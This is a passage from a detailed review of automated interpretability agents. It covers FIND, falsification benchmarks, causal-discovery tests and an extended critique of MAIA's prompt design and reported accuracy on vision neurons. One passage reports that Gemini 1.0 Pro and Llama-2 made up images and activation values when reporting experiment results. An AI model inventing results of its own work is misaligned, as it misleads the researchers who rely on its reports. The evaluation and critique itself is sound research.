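These percentages are not comparable with GPT-4's 0.23 on FIND's strings because many of the functions are harder and the agents had a testing tool that FIND's agents did not. Some functions may also be familiar to the models from training. When Wei and colleagues let the agent see the original function names, such as "is_palindrome", o3-mini's success rate rose to 59.5% and GPT-4o's to 37.8%.

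Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, tested models on 96 hidden systems, which include code, circuits, ciphers, moving objects and game opponents. A model gets ten or twenty turns to explore a system, then must predict its outputs on new inputs or, in the games, beat the opponent. OpenAI's o3 did best of the 19 models, averaging over 70% on most kinds of easy system and about 40% on most kinds of hard system. Giving models twenty turns instead of ten, along with a second attempt at each answer, raised their average accuracy by more than ten points on code, circuits and puzzles but made almost no difference on ciphers and games.

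### Is it the data or the choosing?

Geng and colleagues ran the control that FIND lacked. They gave GPT-4o three kinds of black box: short programs that turn a list of numbers into a single number, rules for which strings of letters are allowed, and an equation from economics with unknown weights. When GPT-4o saw only randomly chosen examples, it stopped improving after about ten, while a Bayesian algorithm kept improving up to a hundred. GPT-4o kept improving on all three tasks when it could choose its own queries.

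Geng and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the queries and answers from those runs as ready-made examples. It did worse than when it had chosen the queries itself, although the data were the same. Llama-3.3-70B also learned less from GPT-4o's queries than from its own. The Bayesian algorithm did not consistently learn more from GPT-4o's queries than from random examples, which suggests the queries were not especially good. The researchers conclude that querying helps partly because the model tests and refines its own beliefs, and they point out that people learning by experiment show the same pattern.

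Another possible explanation is that some of the benefit of being an agent comes from stopping to analyse results every few queries. The model that received the ready-made examples did not receive the written analysis that had gone into producing them, so it had also done less reasoning. When GPT-4o analysed its results before making further queries, its score rose from 43.4 to 50.8 on the programs and from 24.1 to 34.7 on the letter rules.

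The study by Yin and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and o4-mini explore circuits and ciphers, either seeing the answer right after each query or seeing all the answers together after the last one, which made it impossible to adapt their queries. The scores were almost the same in both conditions. In one circuit with eight inputs, o4-mini switched on mostly one input at a time, in order, even though it could see each result, and then got every test question wrong. The models chose their own inputs but hardly used earlier results to choose them. Ten queries left little room to adapt, and the experiment covered only three models on two tasks, so it does not show what a stronger model would do with more queries.

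Geng and colleagues also read 20 bad answers that GPT-4o gave for each kind of black box when it only had random examples. In 17 of the 20 program failures, its explanation was too complicated. In 16 of the 20 equation failures, it had overlooked what the data showed. GPT-4 also overlooked what the data showed when it misplaced the drop in the numeric run, but it had collected that data itself.

### Looking for evidence against a guess

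An agent can run many experiments and still learn little if it expects every result to confirm its guess. Psychologists have studied this since 1960, when Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. Many guessed "even numbers going up by two" and tried triples like 8, 10, 12. The rule was any three increasing numbers, so their triples kept fitting and they never learned that their guess was too narrow.

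Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, ran a version of this with eleven model set-ups and new rules, such as all three numbers being odd or the middle number being the largest. GPT-4o found the rule in 11% of games and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73%. Models that more often proposed triples that violated their own guess tended to do better. The paper also tested two prompts borrowed from psychology. One told the model to propose a triple that was the opposite of the last one in some respect, and the other asked it to find two complementary rules instead of one. In the six set-ups with long reasoning, the two prompts together raised average success from 42% to 56%. In the five without it, the "opposite" prompt raised average success from 19% to 25%, but the two-rule prompt lowered it to 13%.

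*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) uses words instead of numbers, which makes it the closest successor to FIND's concept neurons. The model is given three things that fit a hidden category, for example three vertebrates when the category is "animal". It proposes further triples, is told whether they fit, and has up to 20 turns to name the category. GPT-5.2-Chat did best of the twelve models, naming the category in 75% of 100 games. The best model without long reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, did so in 41%. Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were ones it predicted would confirm its guess, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without long reasoning. Across the twelve models, the correlation between this share and success was −0.78.

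The games are designed to favour such testing, because the examples always come from a narrower category than the answer. Only inputs outside a guess can show that it is too narrow, while inputs inside it can show that it is too broad. In FIND's "road transport" run, the low number returned for "train" showed that "ground transportation" was too broad. Had the agent guessed "cars", it would have needed to try "bus" or "motorcycle" to find out that the guess was too narrow. An agent describing a neuron does not know whether its guess is too narrow or too broad, so it needs to test inputs both inside and outside that guess.

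### Controlled experiments and the newest models

In late 2026, the strongest model could solve some tasks of this sort completely. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) hides a network of causes and effects among variables with meaningless names. The agent must name the variables that directly affect an outcome, and it has a budget for observing variables or setting some of them to chosen values. The reliable method is to change one variable while holding the others fixed, as removing only the dog from a photograph shows whether a neuron responds to the dog. In one comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being prompted to and named exactly the right causes every time. Two other models that also ran controlled experiments unprompted scored 60% and 53%.

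Most of the 13 models did not run properly controlled experiments by themselves. Liu and colleagues traced wrong answers to the step that caused them, and in the simpler, linear tasks they attributed 94.4% of those errors to the design of the experiments. They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 experimental results to work from. It found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 tasks when the experiments were properly controlled, and in 9 of 15 when the other variables were free to change.

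This looks like the reverse of GPT-4's numeric run, where the experiments were fine but GPT-4 misinterpreted the results. The contrast is weaker than it appears from the 94.4% figure, which depends partly on what counts as evidence. In 80% of the linear runs with stored observations, the agents already had enough data to work out the causes statistically, without further experiments, but did not do the analysis.

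With a written five-step procedure, three models that had never run a controlled experiment ran between 2.7 and 4.5 per task, and their success rates were 87%, 73% and 40%. Liu and colleagues also raised the budget 125-fold for an agent without extra tools. Its success rate rose from 17% to 78%, though it still ran almost no controlled experiments. The extra money let the agent test more variables but did not improve the tests. This suggests that a higher limit on the number of experiments would mostly help an agent that describes neurons with its initial search for inputs that activate the neuron.

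Another way to judge how well an agent chooses experiments is to compare it with standard statistical methods. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) does this for identifying a hidden kinetic mechanism, the process that determines how fast a system changes. It uses two baselines: one spreads its experiments evenly over the possible settings, and the other uses Bayesian optimisation. After five rounds, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than both baselines. GPT-5.4 only matched the better baseline, and GPT-4o was close to the weaker one. FIND had no such comparison, so its scores cannot show whether GPT-4 chose inputs better than a simple rule would have.

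Newer agents can also check their conclusions against their own records. *Schema* (2026) describes an agent that writes each hypothesis as a program, runs the program against everything it has observed, and uses it to plan the next experiment. The agent solved all 21 public games in a benchmark of games with hidden rules. The checking step is probably important, since writing the hypothesis as Python did not help GPT-4o in the experiments by Geng and colleagues. It scored 19.2 on list programs when it did this and 43.4 when it wrote down no hypothesis. GPT-4 also ended its numeric run by writing a program, but it could run only the hidden function. If it had been able to run its own code on the inputs it had already tried, the value at x = 0 would have shown the mistake.

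## How does MAIA run an experiment on a vision neuron?

MAIA (Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent) investigates a neuron by writing short Python programs that test it on images. It is built on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images as well as text. The agents in FIND had one command, which sent words or numbers to a hidden function. But Rott Shaham and colleagues, who presented MAIA at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, gave it a library of functions for finding, generating and editing images, several of which it can combine in a single program.

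At the start of each run, GPT-4V receives the library's documentation, with sample code, and a description of the task. It then alternates between forming hypotheses and testing them, writing the code for one experiment at a time. The surrounding program runs the code and returns the results. The researchers could give the same agent other jobs, such as looking for biases in a classifier, by rewriting the task description.

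### What the agent sees of the neuron

A part of the library called System connects the agent to the neuron. The agent passes it a list of images and gets back an activation value and a masked copy of each image. The activation value is the highest anywhere in the image rather than the average, so one small object can produce a high value even if the neuron is inactive everywhere else. The masked copy is dark except where the neuron's activation map exceeds its 95th percentile.

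The mask lets the agent see where the neuron responded. In a picture of a man walking a dog, a mask that leaves only the leash visible makes it unlikely that the neuron detects men or dogs. But the visible region may not contain everything that caused the response, because in deeper layers the value at each position depends on a wide area of the picture. A neuron that responds to grass near animals may be most active on the grass, and the mask would then darken the animal even though the response also depends on it.

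Earlier visual reasoning programs used text-only language models that called other models to process images. Rott Shaham and colleagues chose a backbone model that takes images directly because MAIA has to interpret images and numbers together over many rounds.

### Finding, making and changing pictures

The other part of the library, called Tools, has six functions:

| Function | What it does | Built on |
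|---|---|---|
| dataset_exemplars | Finds the 15 images that activate the neuron most | ImageNet |
| text2image | Generates images from written prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| edit_images | Generates images and makes an altered copy of each | InstructPix2Pix |
| describe_images | Describes the visible region of each image | A second GPT-4V instance |
| summarize_images | Describes what a set of images has in common | A second GPT-4V instance |
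| log_experiment | Saves results for later rounds | Stored text and images |

MAIA often starts by fetching the exemplars from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs widely used to train image classifiers, although the task prompt does not prescribe an order. MAIA then does not have to search for a first strong response, a search that held GPT-4 back on FIND's concept neurons. The exemplars also give it activations to compare later results with.

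The agent can separate features that the exemplars share by using Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to show one object in several settings. In one example from the documentation, the first prompt describes a fox and a rabbit watching a film under a starry sky. The second replaces the rabbit with a bear, and the third moves the scene to sunrise.

Generating pictures adds a source of error that FIND did not have. FIND's functions received the exact word the agent typed, but MAIA's neuron receives a picture that another model generates from the agent's prompt, and the picture may not match the prompt. If the agent asks for a bear and Stable Diffusion leaves it out, a low activation doesn't show how the neuron responds to bears. The agent can catch this error if it checks the picture.

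For more controlled comparisons, the agent can use InstructPix2Pix, which edits an existing picture according to a written instruction and should leave most of the scene unchanged. In one experiment, MAIA added antelope horns to a horse, a combination that hardly any photograph would contain. The documentation advises the agent to phrase edits as replacements, such as "replace the bowtie with a plain shirt", because the editor often fails when told to remove something.

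According to the published documentation, MAIA's editing function generates a picture from a text prompt and then edits that picture. The agent therefore cannot take one of the 15 exemplars and replace only the tie. It has to generate a new picture that activates the neuron before it can test which part is responsible.

The two description functions are meant to limit confirmation bias by sending the images to a new instance of GPT-4V without the hypotheses or earlier results. MAIA tends to use these functions when its earlier hypotheses have failed or when the images are complicated. The protection is limited because the new instance is the same model and will tend to misinterpret the same images, and because the main agent, which has access to the hypotheses, still chooses the next experiment.

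The log is the agent's memory. Atkinson and Feucht explain that the program includes logged results in later prompts, and the documentation says that results the agent does not log are unavailable afterwards. Rott Shaham and colleagues tell the agent to log something after every experiment but let it choose what. If it logged only the images that fitted its preferred hypothesis, it would lose the evidence against that hypothesis.

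### The bow-tie neuron

In one run described in MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, MAIA retrieved a neuron's exemplars, which showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of their chins and necks. It proposed that the neuron might respond to facial expressions, chins or neckties. MAIA could not tell from these images alone which was right, because a picture of a man in a tie usually shows his face and chin as well.

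MAIA then generated and edited images to test each hypothesis separately. An experiment of this kind looks roughly like this in code, with invented prompts:

```python
def run_experiment(system, tools):
    people = ["a man in an open-necked shirt"] * 2
    changes = ["replace the open collar with a bow tie",
               "change his expression to a broad smile"]
    images, titles = tools.edit_images(people, changes)
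    values, masked = system.neuron(images)
    notes = tools.describe_images(masked, titles)
    tools.log_experiment(values, masked, titles, notes)
```

The editing function returns each original followed by its altered copy, so this program produces two pairs of images and an activation for each image. If the neuron responds to facial expressions, the smile should change the activation and the bow tie should make little difference. If it responds to things worn around the neck, the reverse should happen. A neuron that responds to chins should respond about equally to all four images, unless the bow tie covers the chin.

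When MAIA added a bow tie to a picture of a face, the neuron's response increased. This is evidence against the neuron responding to expressions or chins, since the face was there before the edit. MAIA also tested bow ties on a pet and on a child. If the response stays high on a pet, the neuron does not need a human face or a man in formal dress to respond. The exemplars alone could not have shown this.

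One successful edit shows only that some part of the change raised the activation, which is weaker than Tamar Rott Shaham's statement that the approach lets the team "determine the specific cause of the neuron's activity". An editor asked for a bow tie may also add a stiff collar or a dark jacket. If the visible region of the masked copy covers only the bow tie, the jacket is a less likely cause. The edit also doesn't show how general the concept is. The hypothesis was neckties and the test used a bow tie, so the neuron might respond to both, to anything knotted at the throat, or mostly to bow ties. Testing pictures of long ties, scarves and ribbons would help narrow down which.

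The excerpts Rott Shaham and colleagues show are often much shorter than the full runs. For comparison, they had eight human interpretability researchers describe neurons by writing programs with the same library. The median was seven rounds per neuron, but a difficult neuron could take up to 39.

### The prompt as an experimental protocol

In the task prompt, Rott Shaham and colleagues instruct the agent to summarise what the activating images have in common after each experiment, without being influenced by its previous hypotheses. The agent should then list several hypotheses, which can name different concepts, explain the same images in different ways or describe one concept at different levels of generality. The next experiment should test "ALL" of them, and the agent may repeat an experiment if it is unsure of the result.

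Keeping a list of hypotheses is a reasonable defence against the mistake that Wason's volunteers made with number triples. An agent whose list contains "bow ties", "anything worn around the neck" and "formal clothes" has to try inputs on which these differ. A scarf separates "bow ties" from "anything worn around the neck", and a dinner jacket with an open collar separates "anything worn around the neck" from "formal clothes". The list helps less if the right answer is far from everything on it, since the agent can test three wrong hypotheses thoroughly and keep the best of them.

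The prompt sets no minimum number of images for each hypothesis and gives no guidance on how large a difference in activation counts. It also includes no request for unrelated images, which would show the neuron's usual activation level. Under the prompt's instructions, MAIA should continue until it has proved or disproved every hypothesis, and stop when it is confident after several experiments. Human researchers stop at a similar point, but the rule is reliable only to the extent that the model's confidence matches its evidence. According to MIT CSAIL, MAIA sometimes drew conclusions too early from very little evidence.

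MAIA's final answer consists of a longer description and a short label. Rott Shaham and colleagues want the description to be specific, as in "dogs running on the grass" rather than "dog". They also want it to cover everything the neuron responds to, with unrelated concepts joined by "OR".

An agent asked for a specific description can include details that it never varied. Suppose it generates ten pictures of dogs and happens to put them all on lawns. "Dogs on grass" will fit all ten results, but the grass comes from the agent's own prompts. To justify mentioning grass, the agent would have to show that the activation falls when the dog is somewhere else.

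The task is also limited to concepts that "maximally activate" the neuron. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting descriptions are not enough to predict the full range of a neuron's activity. If a neuron responds strongly to bow ties and moderately to all shiny fabric, MAIA could mention only bow ties and still complete the task as instructed.

### A rule that favours extreme images

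MAIA is instructed to update its hypotheses only if the new activations are higher than those in previous experiments, which conflicts with the rest of the procedure. Rott Shaham and colleagues do not explain this rule, but it may exist because the image tools are unreliable. A low activation can come from a badly drawn picture, while a new high is better evidence that the agent is getting closer to what the neuron responds to.

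Taken literally, however, the rule makes the agent ignore results that would disprove its hypothesis. If a neuron responds strongly to a dog on a lawn and weakly to a dog on a kitchen floor, the weak response is the reason to give up "dog". But because that response is lower than the earlier one, an agent following the rule would keep "dog" on its list. The rule also contradicts the instruction to disprove hypotheses, because disproving one usually requires low activations.

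The rule is a particular problem for polysemantic neurons. Suppose a neuron returns about 10 for cat faces and 6 for the fronts of cars. Once the agent has tested cats, no car will exceed those results, so the rule won't lead it to add cars to its hypotheses. Yet the same prompt includes a request to describe every concept the neuron responds to.

A new high can also occur by chance. Suppose the agent tests two equally large batches of dog pictures, one on beaches and one in forests, and the neuron does not respond to the background. The second batch will still contain the highest activation half the time. With seven such batches, each with a different background, the agent would see an average of about 1.6 new highs after the first batch (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/7). Each time, the rule would let it add an irrelevant background to its hypothesis. Comparing the batches' averages would be much safer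 than comparing their highest values.

The function that fetches the exemplars can also set an activation threshold. If later results fall below it, the log includes an instruction to continue experimenting. This should stop the agent from settling for pictures that barely activate the neuron, but it also gives the agent the goal of matching the ImageNet photographs that activate it most.

MAIA has made the kind of error one would expect from this rule. In one run, it generated an underwater scene with a higher activation than the exemplars, stopped testing and gave a description too specific to that image. The rule may not have caused this, since language models often settle on a hypothesis too early without such an instruction. GPT-4V also seems not to have followed the rule strictly, because it responded to failed hypotheses by asking for blind descriptions. Rott Shaham and colleagues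 tested MAIA without some of its tools but not without this rule, so nobody knows how much difference it makes. They kept the rule in the prompt for finding biases in a classifier, where part of the agent's task is to find settings that produce low activations.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a later method, explicitly searches for concepts that produce high activations. It starts with a scoreboard of ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept. An image generator then makes five images of the concept, and their average activation is the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a more general concept that covers the top three, and the method returns the concept with the highest score. For one neuron, the search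 moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting".

Averaging five pictures makes LINE less likely than MAIA to be misled by a single image that happens to activate the neuron strongly, and the last step can correct descriptions that are too narrow. But LINE has no step for refuting a concept. On a standard classifier, ResNet-50, pictures generated from LINE's labels activated the neuron more than control pictures did 97% of the time, compared with 87% for CLIP-Dissect, though this test is close to what LINE optimises. Zaigrajew and colleagues also found that the correlation between a neuron's activation on an image and how well the image fitted the label was only about 0.08 for LINE and 0.03 for CLIP-Dissect. Some of that weakness may come from the model that judged the fit, but a label can pick out images with high activations and still predict little about activations on other images.

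### Other backbones and later agents

GPT-4V was hard to replace in 2024. Rott Shaham and colleagues tried LLaVA-NeXT, an open model, and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which was then free up to a usage limit. Both understood the task and wrote code that used the library, but they tended to describe the pictures instead of revising their hypotheses. They often copied sample code from the documentation, including its prompt, "a dog standing on the grass". After one such experiment, Gemini reported a cat lying on the grass with an activation of 14.21. It had made up both the picture and the number, much as Llama-2 had made up results in FIND. LLaVA-NeXT's code often failed to run, and the model could take only one image at a time, which made comparisons difficult.

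In 2025, Camuñas and colleagues introduced OpenMAIA, which, like MAIA, gives a multimodal language model tools to select exemplars and to generate and edit images. Zaigrajew and colleagues consider MAIA and OpenMAIA complex and hard to interpret, and offer LINE as a simpler alternative that follows a fixed sequence of steps and uses only two models.

In October 2026, *AnyBottle* proposed using this kind of testing to name sparse autoencoder features rather than neurons. The agent would name only the few dozen features that a particular classifier uses, since testing all the thousands would cost too much. *AnyBottle* treats the agent's names as drafts for a person to check. An accurate name does not show whether the classifier should use the feature, but a person who knows the subject may recognise that the feature is a background or other irrelevant cue.

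## How accurate were MAIA's descriptions in its authors' own tests?

Rott Shaham and colleagues reported that MAIA's descriptions were better than MILAN's and "comparable to those generated by expert human experimenters". Their data support the claim about MILAN on all three vision models they tested. The data also support the comparison with experts fairly well for artificial neurons with simple concepts. For neurons in real models, the human descriptions were more useful than MAIA's to people predicting what a neuron would respond to.

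### Predicting activations on new images

The team took 100 neurons from each of three models: ResNet-152, a convolutional classifier trained on labelled ImageNet photographs; DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels; and CLIP-RN50, the part of CLIP that processes images. They picked neurons at random within each layer but took more from the later layers, which have more interpretable features. MAIA and MILAN described every neuron. The eight human researchers described a quarter of them, using MAIA's tools and task prompt.

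Rott Shaham and colleagues graded the descriptions by how well they predicted activations on images that none of the methods had seen:

1. GPT-4 reads one description of the neuron, such as "intricate masks". It writes seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron strongly, such as a Venetian mask, and seven for unrelated images, such as a red bus.
2. GPT-4 does the same for the other two descriptions of that neuron, which makes a pool of 42 prompts.
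3. For each description, another instance of GPT-4 picks the seven prompts in the pool that fit it best and the seven that fit it worst.
4. DALL-E 3, an image generator from OpenAI, makes the pictures, and the team measures the neuron's activation on each one.

The best-fitting images are called positive and the worst-fitting ones neutral. If a description is accurate, the average activation should be high on the positive images and low on the neutral ones.

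This predictive test can catch the error that top exemplars hide. If a neuron responds to grass but a method describes it as "dogs", GPT-4 will probably request some images of dogs on sofas and pavements. The neuron's low activations on those images will reduce the positive average.

The test is less good at catching omissions, although the team pooled the methods' prompts partly for this purpose. If a neuron responds to trains or dogs and one method reports only "trains", GPT-4 may pick another method's dog prompts as neutral images for that description, and their high activations would count against it. But suppose only one method found the dogs, and four of its prompts show them. If GPT-4 picked seven neutral prompts at random from those four and 21 unrelated ones, it would pick only about one dog prompt. The neutral average would rise a little, and the positive average, which comes only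 from train images, would not fall. If no method found the dogs, the pool would probably contain no dog prompts, and the test could not reveal the omission. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that the test mainly ranks methods against each other and is informative only if the methods produce relevant prompts.

### Average scores

The table gives the average activation on positive images, then on neutral images. It includes CLIP-Dissect, the one-pass method that picks words from a list. The team reported CLIP-Dissect's scores only in an appendix.

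| Method | ResNet-152 | DINO | CLIP-RN50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 2.99 / 1.42 | 1.03 / −0.32 | 2.79 / 1.74 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.37 / 1.14 | 0.44 / −0.20 | 3.36 / 1.55 |
| MAIA | 3.50 / 1.33 | 1.93 / −0.22 | 3.41 / 1.75 |
| Humans | 4.15 / 1.34 | 1.97 / −0.23 | 3.29 / 1.89 |

Three of the published DINO averages are doubtful. MAIA's average for neutral images is published as 0.54, much higher than the other neutral averages. The results for individual layers, weighted by the number of neurons in each, give −0.22, so 0.54 is almost certainly a misprint. The published human averages are 1.97 for positive images and −0.23 for neutral ones, but the layer results give 2.75 and −0.55. If the layer results are right, humans led MAIA on DINO's positive images by about 0.8, rather than the 0.04 implied by the published averages.

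MAIA had higher averages than MILAN on positive images in all three models, and larger differences between its positive and neutral averages. It also had slightly higher positive averages than CLIP-Dissect on the two convolutional models, but CLIP-Dissect had lower neutral averages and therefore larger differences. These were 2.23 for CLIP-Dissect and 2.17 for MAIA on ResNet-152, and 1.81 and 1.66 on CLIP-RN50. MAIA was far ahead of CLIP-Dissect only on DINO, where the differences were 2.15 and 0.64.

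CLIP-Dissect may even have been at a disadvantage. A pool of 42 prompts is just enough for 14 each from MAIA, MILAN and the humans, so CLIP-Dissect's labels probably had to be matched to prompts written for other descriptions. On the convolutional models, this test therefore gives little reason to prefer MAIA, which runs dozens of experiments per neuron, to CLIP-Dissect, which runs none. Several members of the team had built MILAN, which made it a natural baseline, but a stronger one was available.

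### Where the lead came from

On ResNet-152, nearly all of MAIA's lead over MILAN came from the last of the network's four main blocks:

| Part of ResNet-152 | Neurons | MILAN | MAIA | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 10 | 7.23 / 3.38 | 7.28 / 3.53 | 7.83 / 3.16 |
| Block 1 | 15 | 0.82 / 0.73 | 0.78 / 0.69 | 0.46 / 0.64 |
| Block 2 | 20 | 0.98 / 0.92 | 1.02 / 0.90 | 0.83 / 0.95 |
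| Block 3 | 25 | 1.28 / 0.72 | 1.28 / 0.70 | 2.59 / 0.58 |
| Block 4 | 30 | 5.41 / 2.04 | 7.10 / 1.74 | 7.89 / 1.99 |

Before block 4, the positive averages for MAIA and MILAN never differ by more than 0.05. Similarly, in the other two models, about 88% of MAIA's lead on CLIP-RN50 comes from the last block, and about 78% of its lead on DINO comes from layer 9. MAIA's experiments therefore helped mostly with neurons that respond to whole objects or other things that are easy to name and draw.

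In blocks 1 and 2 of ResNet-152, no method's descriptions predicted neuron activations well. The human descriptions did worst: images that should have activated the neurons activated them less than unrelated images did. The same happened in the first two blocks of CLIP-RN50. Neurons this early in a network often respond to edges, small textures or colour contrasts, which appear in almost any picture, so it is hard to write a prompt for a photograph without, for example, diagonal edges. The low scores may therefore come from the test as much as from the descriptions, and equal scores for MAIA and humans in these layers are little evidence that their descriptions are equally good.

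The human scores for single layers also depend on very few neurons. In block 3, they cover a quarter of the 25 neurons, or about six, so one or two neurons could account for much of the humans' lead there. The published table has no margins of error.

### Artificial neurons for pictures

The predictive test can rank descriptions but cannot show whether any of them is right, so Rott Shaham and colleagues built synthetic vision neurons, much as they had built FIND's functions.

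Each of the 85 neurons combines two existing models. Grounded DINO, which is different from the DINO described above, searches an image for whatever a piece of text names and draws a box around it. SAM, a model that outlines objects, then turns the box into a precise mask. For a "stripes" neuron, Grounded DINO receives the word "stripes", and its score for how well the box fits the word becomes the neuron's activation. MAIA receives the activation and a masked image, just as it does from a real neuron. It can also fetch 15 exemplars, which here come from a large collection of captioned web images.

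About half of the neurons respond to one concept, such as "tail" or "pizza". Others imitate polysemantic neurons by responding to either of two concepts, such as trucks or trains. The rest are conditional neurons, which respond to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog only when there is also a leash.

When both concepts of an "A or B" neuron are in the picture, the activation is the average of their two scores. For a "dog or car" neuron, a dog that scores 0.8 alone would score 0.65 next to a car that scores 0.5. An agent that added the car would see the activation fall, and might conclude that the neuron does not respond to cars. Some neurons have conditions that are nearly always met. One responds to bridges only if there is sky, but most photographs of bridges include sky, so the description "bridges" would predict its behaviour almost as well as the full rule.

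Grounded DINO and SAM had to be able to find each concept reliably, which the team checked by hand. This rules out edge detectors and neurons that respond to a shared shape, such as the spokes common to bicycle wheels and flower petals. The synthetic neurons are therefore most similar to the late-layer neurons that MAIA already described best.

### What the judges preferred

Rott Shaham and colleagues hired crowd workers to grade these descriptions in a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) test. Each worker saw the correct label, such as "tail", and picked the better of two descriptions, such as "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". Ten workers made each comparison.

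| Comparison | Share preferring the first |
|---|---|
| MAIA or MILAN | 0.73 |
| MAIA or humans | 0.53 |
| Humans or MILAN | 0.83 |

A score of 0.5 would mean no preference. MAIA clearly beat MILAN, which *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* introduced, even though the team took the test concepts from MILAN's training captions, which should have given MILAN an advantage.

MAIA's result against humans is closer to a tie than a win. The humans described a quarter of the synthetic neurons, about 21, so ten judges per neuron would give about 210 choices. If those choices were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about plus or minus 7 percentage points, giving a range of 0.46 to 0.60. The published margin of 0.1 points is far too small for a sample of this size. The margin of error for MAIA against MILAN should be about 3 points, which still leaves MAIA well ahead.

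The three results are also hard to reconcile. MAIA beat MILAN in 73% of comparisons and humans beat MILAN in 83%, so if the judges' preferences were consistent, humans should have beaten MAIA in about 64%, but they did so in 47%. One possible reason is that MAIA and MILAN were compared on all 85 neurons, while the comparisons with humans covered only the quarter that humans described, which may have been unusual.

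A forced choice also doesn't use the main advantage of synthetic neurons, which is that the right answers are known. The team could have reported how many descriptions were correct, but a 2AFC score only shows which of two descriptions is closer. "Fluffy and textured animal tails" is narrower than "tail" but is still easily chosen as the closer description. The scores also combine all three types of neuron, so they don't show how often MAIA found both halves of an "A or B" neuron or noticed that a neuron responded to dogs only when they had a leash. Those are the cases where an agent's experiments should help most.

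The team also ran the predictive test on the synthetic neurons. MAIA's descriptions again predicted activations better than MILAN's and about as well as those written by humans.

### Were the tools the limit?

Rott Shaham and colleagues then changed MAIA's tools to see which ones mattered, using the neurons that the humans had described. One version could look at exemplars but not generate images, a second could generate images but not fetch exemplars, and a third used DALL-E 3 instead of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They report that the first two did worse on average than the full agent, though neither failed completely, and that DALL-E 3 improved the results.

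The published numbers have only three columns:

| Model | Exemplars only | Stable Diffusion | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.53 / 1.54 | 3.56 / 1.33 | 4.64 / 1.53 |
| DINO | 1.48 / −0.37 | 1.98 / −0.23 | 1.88 / −0.27 |
| CLIP-RN50 | 2.34 / 1.90 | 3.62 / 1.75 | 4.34 / 1.90 |

The middle column's label could refer to either the full agent or the one without exemplars. It is probably the full agent, because the column's neutral averages match the full agent's to within 0.01 on every model. If so, the numbers for generated images alone are missing.

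On that reading, generating images helped much more on some models than on others. It raised the positive average from 2.34 to 3.62 on CLIP-RN50, but by only 0.03 on ResNet-152. The neutral average there also improved, falling by 0.21.

The team conclude from the DALL-E 3 result that MAIA is limited by "the performance of its tools rather than its ability to use them". Better pictures probably did help, since the team saw badly drawn ones lead MAIA to wrong conclusions. But DALL-E 3 also made the test images. When MAIA experiments with DALL-E 3, it learns how the neuron responds to that generator's style, and its description is then graded on more pictures in the same style. A fair comparison would test the descriptions on real photographs or on images from a different generator. The gain was also not universal, since the positive average on DINO fell slightly.

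The human results are evidence against the second half of the team's conclusion. The researchers had the same tools as MAIA but scored 4.15 on ResNet-152, compared with MAIA's 3.50. The choice of neurons does not seem to explain this difference, because MAIA averaged 3.56 on the neurons the humans described, if the middle column is the full agent. The way the humans chose or interpreted their experiments must have helped. The team did not try a stronger backbone than GPT-4V, although *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) later ran MAIA with GPT-4o.

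### How close to human experts?

The human labels came from eight researchers, who each described roughly a dozen of the 75 or so real neurons and 21 synthetic ones. Because only one person described each neuron, there is no way to tell how much experts would disagree, or whether a poor score reflects a difficult neuron or a researcher who gave up early. The researchers knew Python and interpretability research, but they may not have been practised at this particular task.

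Neurons with large activations dominate a plain average, so for the two convolutional models, ResNet-152 and CLIP-RN50, the team also divided each neuron's activations by its own 95th percentile, the value it exceeds 5% of the time. On ResNet-152, positive images then averaged 2.34 for humans, 1.63 for MAIA and 1.51 for MILAN. On CLIP-RN50, they averaged 1.90 for MAIA, 1.53 for MILAN and 1.40 for humans. By this measure, MAIA was well behind the human experts on one model and well ahead on the other, although Rott Shaham and colleagues describe it as "often on par with expert predictions". Its lead on CLIP-RN50 may come largely from the early layers, where the human descriptions were misleading. In the last block, the plain averages on positive images were 4.90 for MAIA and 4.92 for humans.

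Another experiment, in an appendix, avoids some of these problems because it doesn't use GPT-4 or generated pictures. Crowd workers read a description of a neuron and saw four sets of four ImageNet photographs, one that activated the neuron strongly and three that were random. They had to pick the activating set, and guessing would be right 25% of the time. Ten people did this for each of 25 neurons per model.

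| Model | MILAN | MAIA | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66% | 79% | 85% |
| CLIP-RN50 | 57% | 65% | 70% |
| DINO | 48% | 67% | 81% |

The margins of error are 4 to 6 points, so the difference between MAIA and humans on CLIP-RN50 could be due to chance. The 14-point difference on DINO is hard to explain by chance, and it suggests that the larger of the two possible human averages for DINO in the predictive test is correct. On each model, people's accuracy with MAIA's descriptions was about 60% of the way from their accuracy with MILAN's descriptions to their accuracy with human descriptions.

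Like FIND's unit test, this task is lenient because the wrong options are random and mostly easy to rule out. MAIA's exemplars also came from the same ImageNet validation images as the task's photographs, so MAIA may have already seen some of the strongly activating ones when it wrote its description.

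## How do MAIA's descriptions compare in later tests by other researchers?

When researchers at the University of California, San Diego compared five methods of describing vision neurons, MAIA came fourth or last, depending on how they combined the ratings. The top three methods run no experiments. The researchers measured how well each description matched a neuron's activations, both high and low, across all images. Rott Shaham and colleagues had mostly checked whether MAIA's descriptions picked out images that activate a neuron strongly, which is an easier test.

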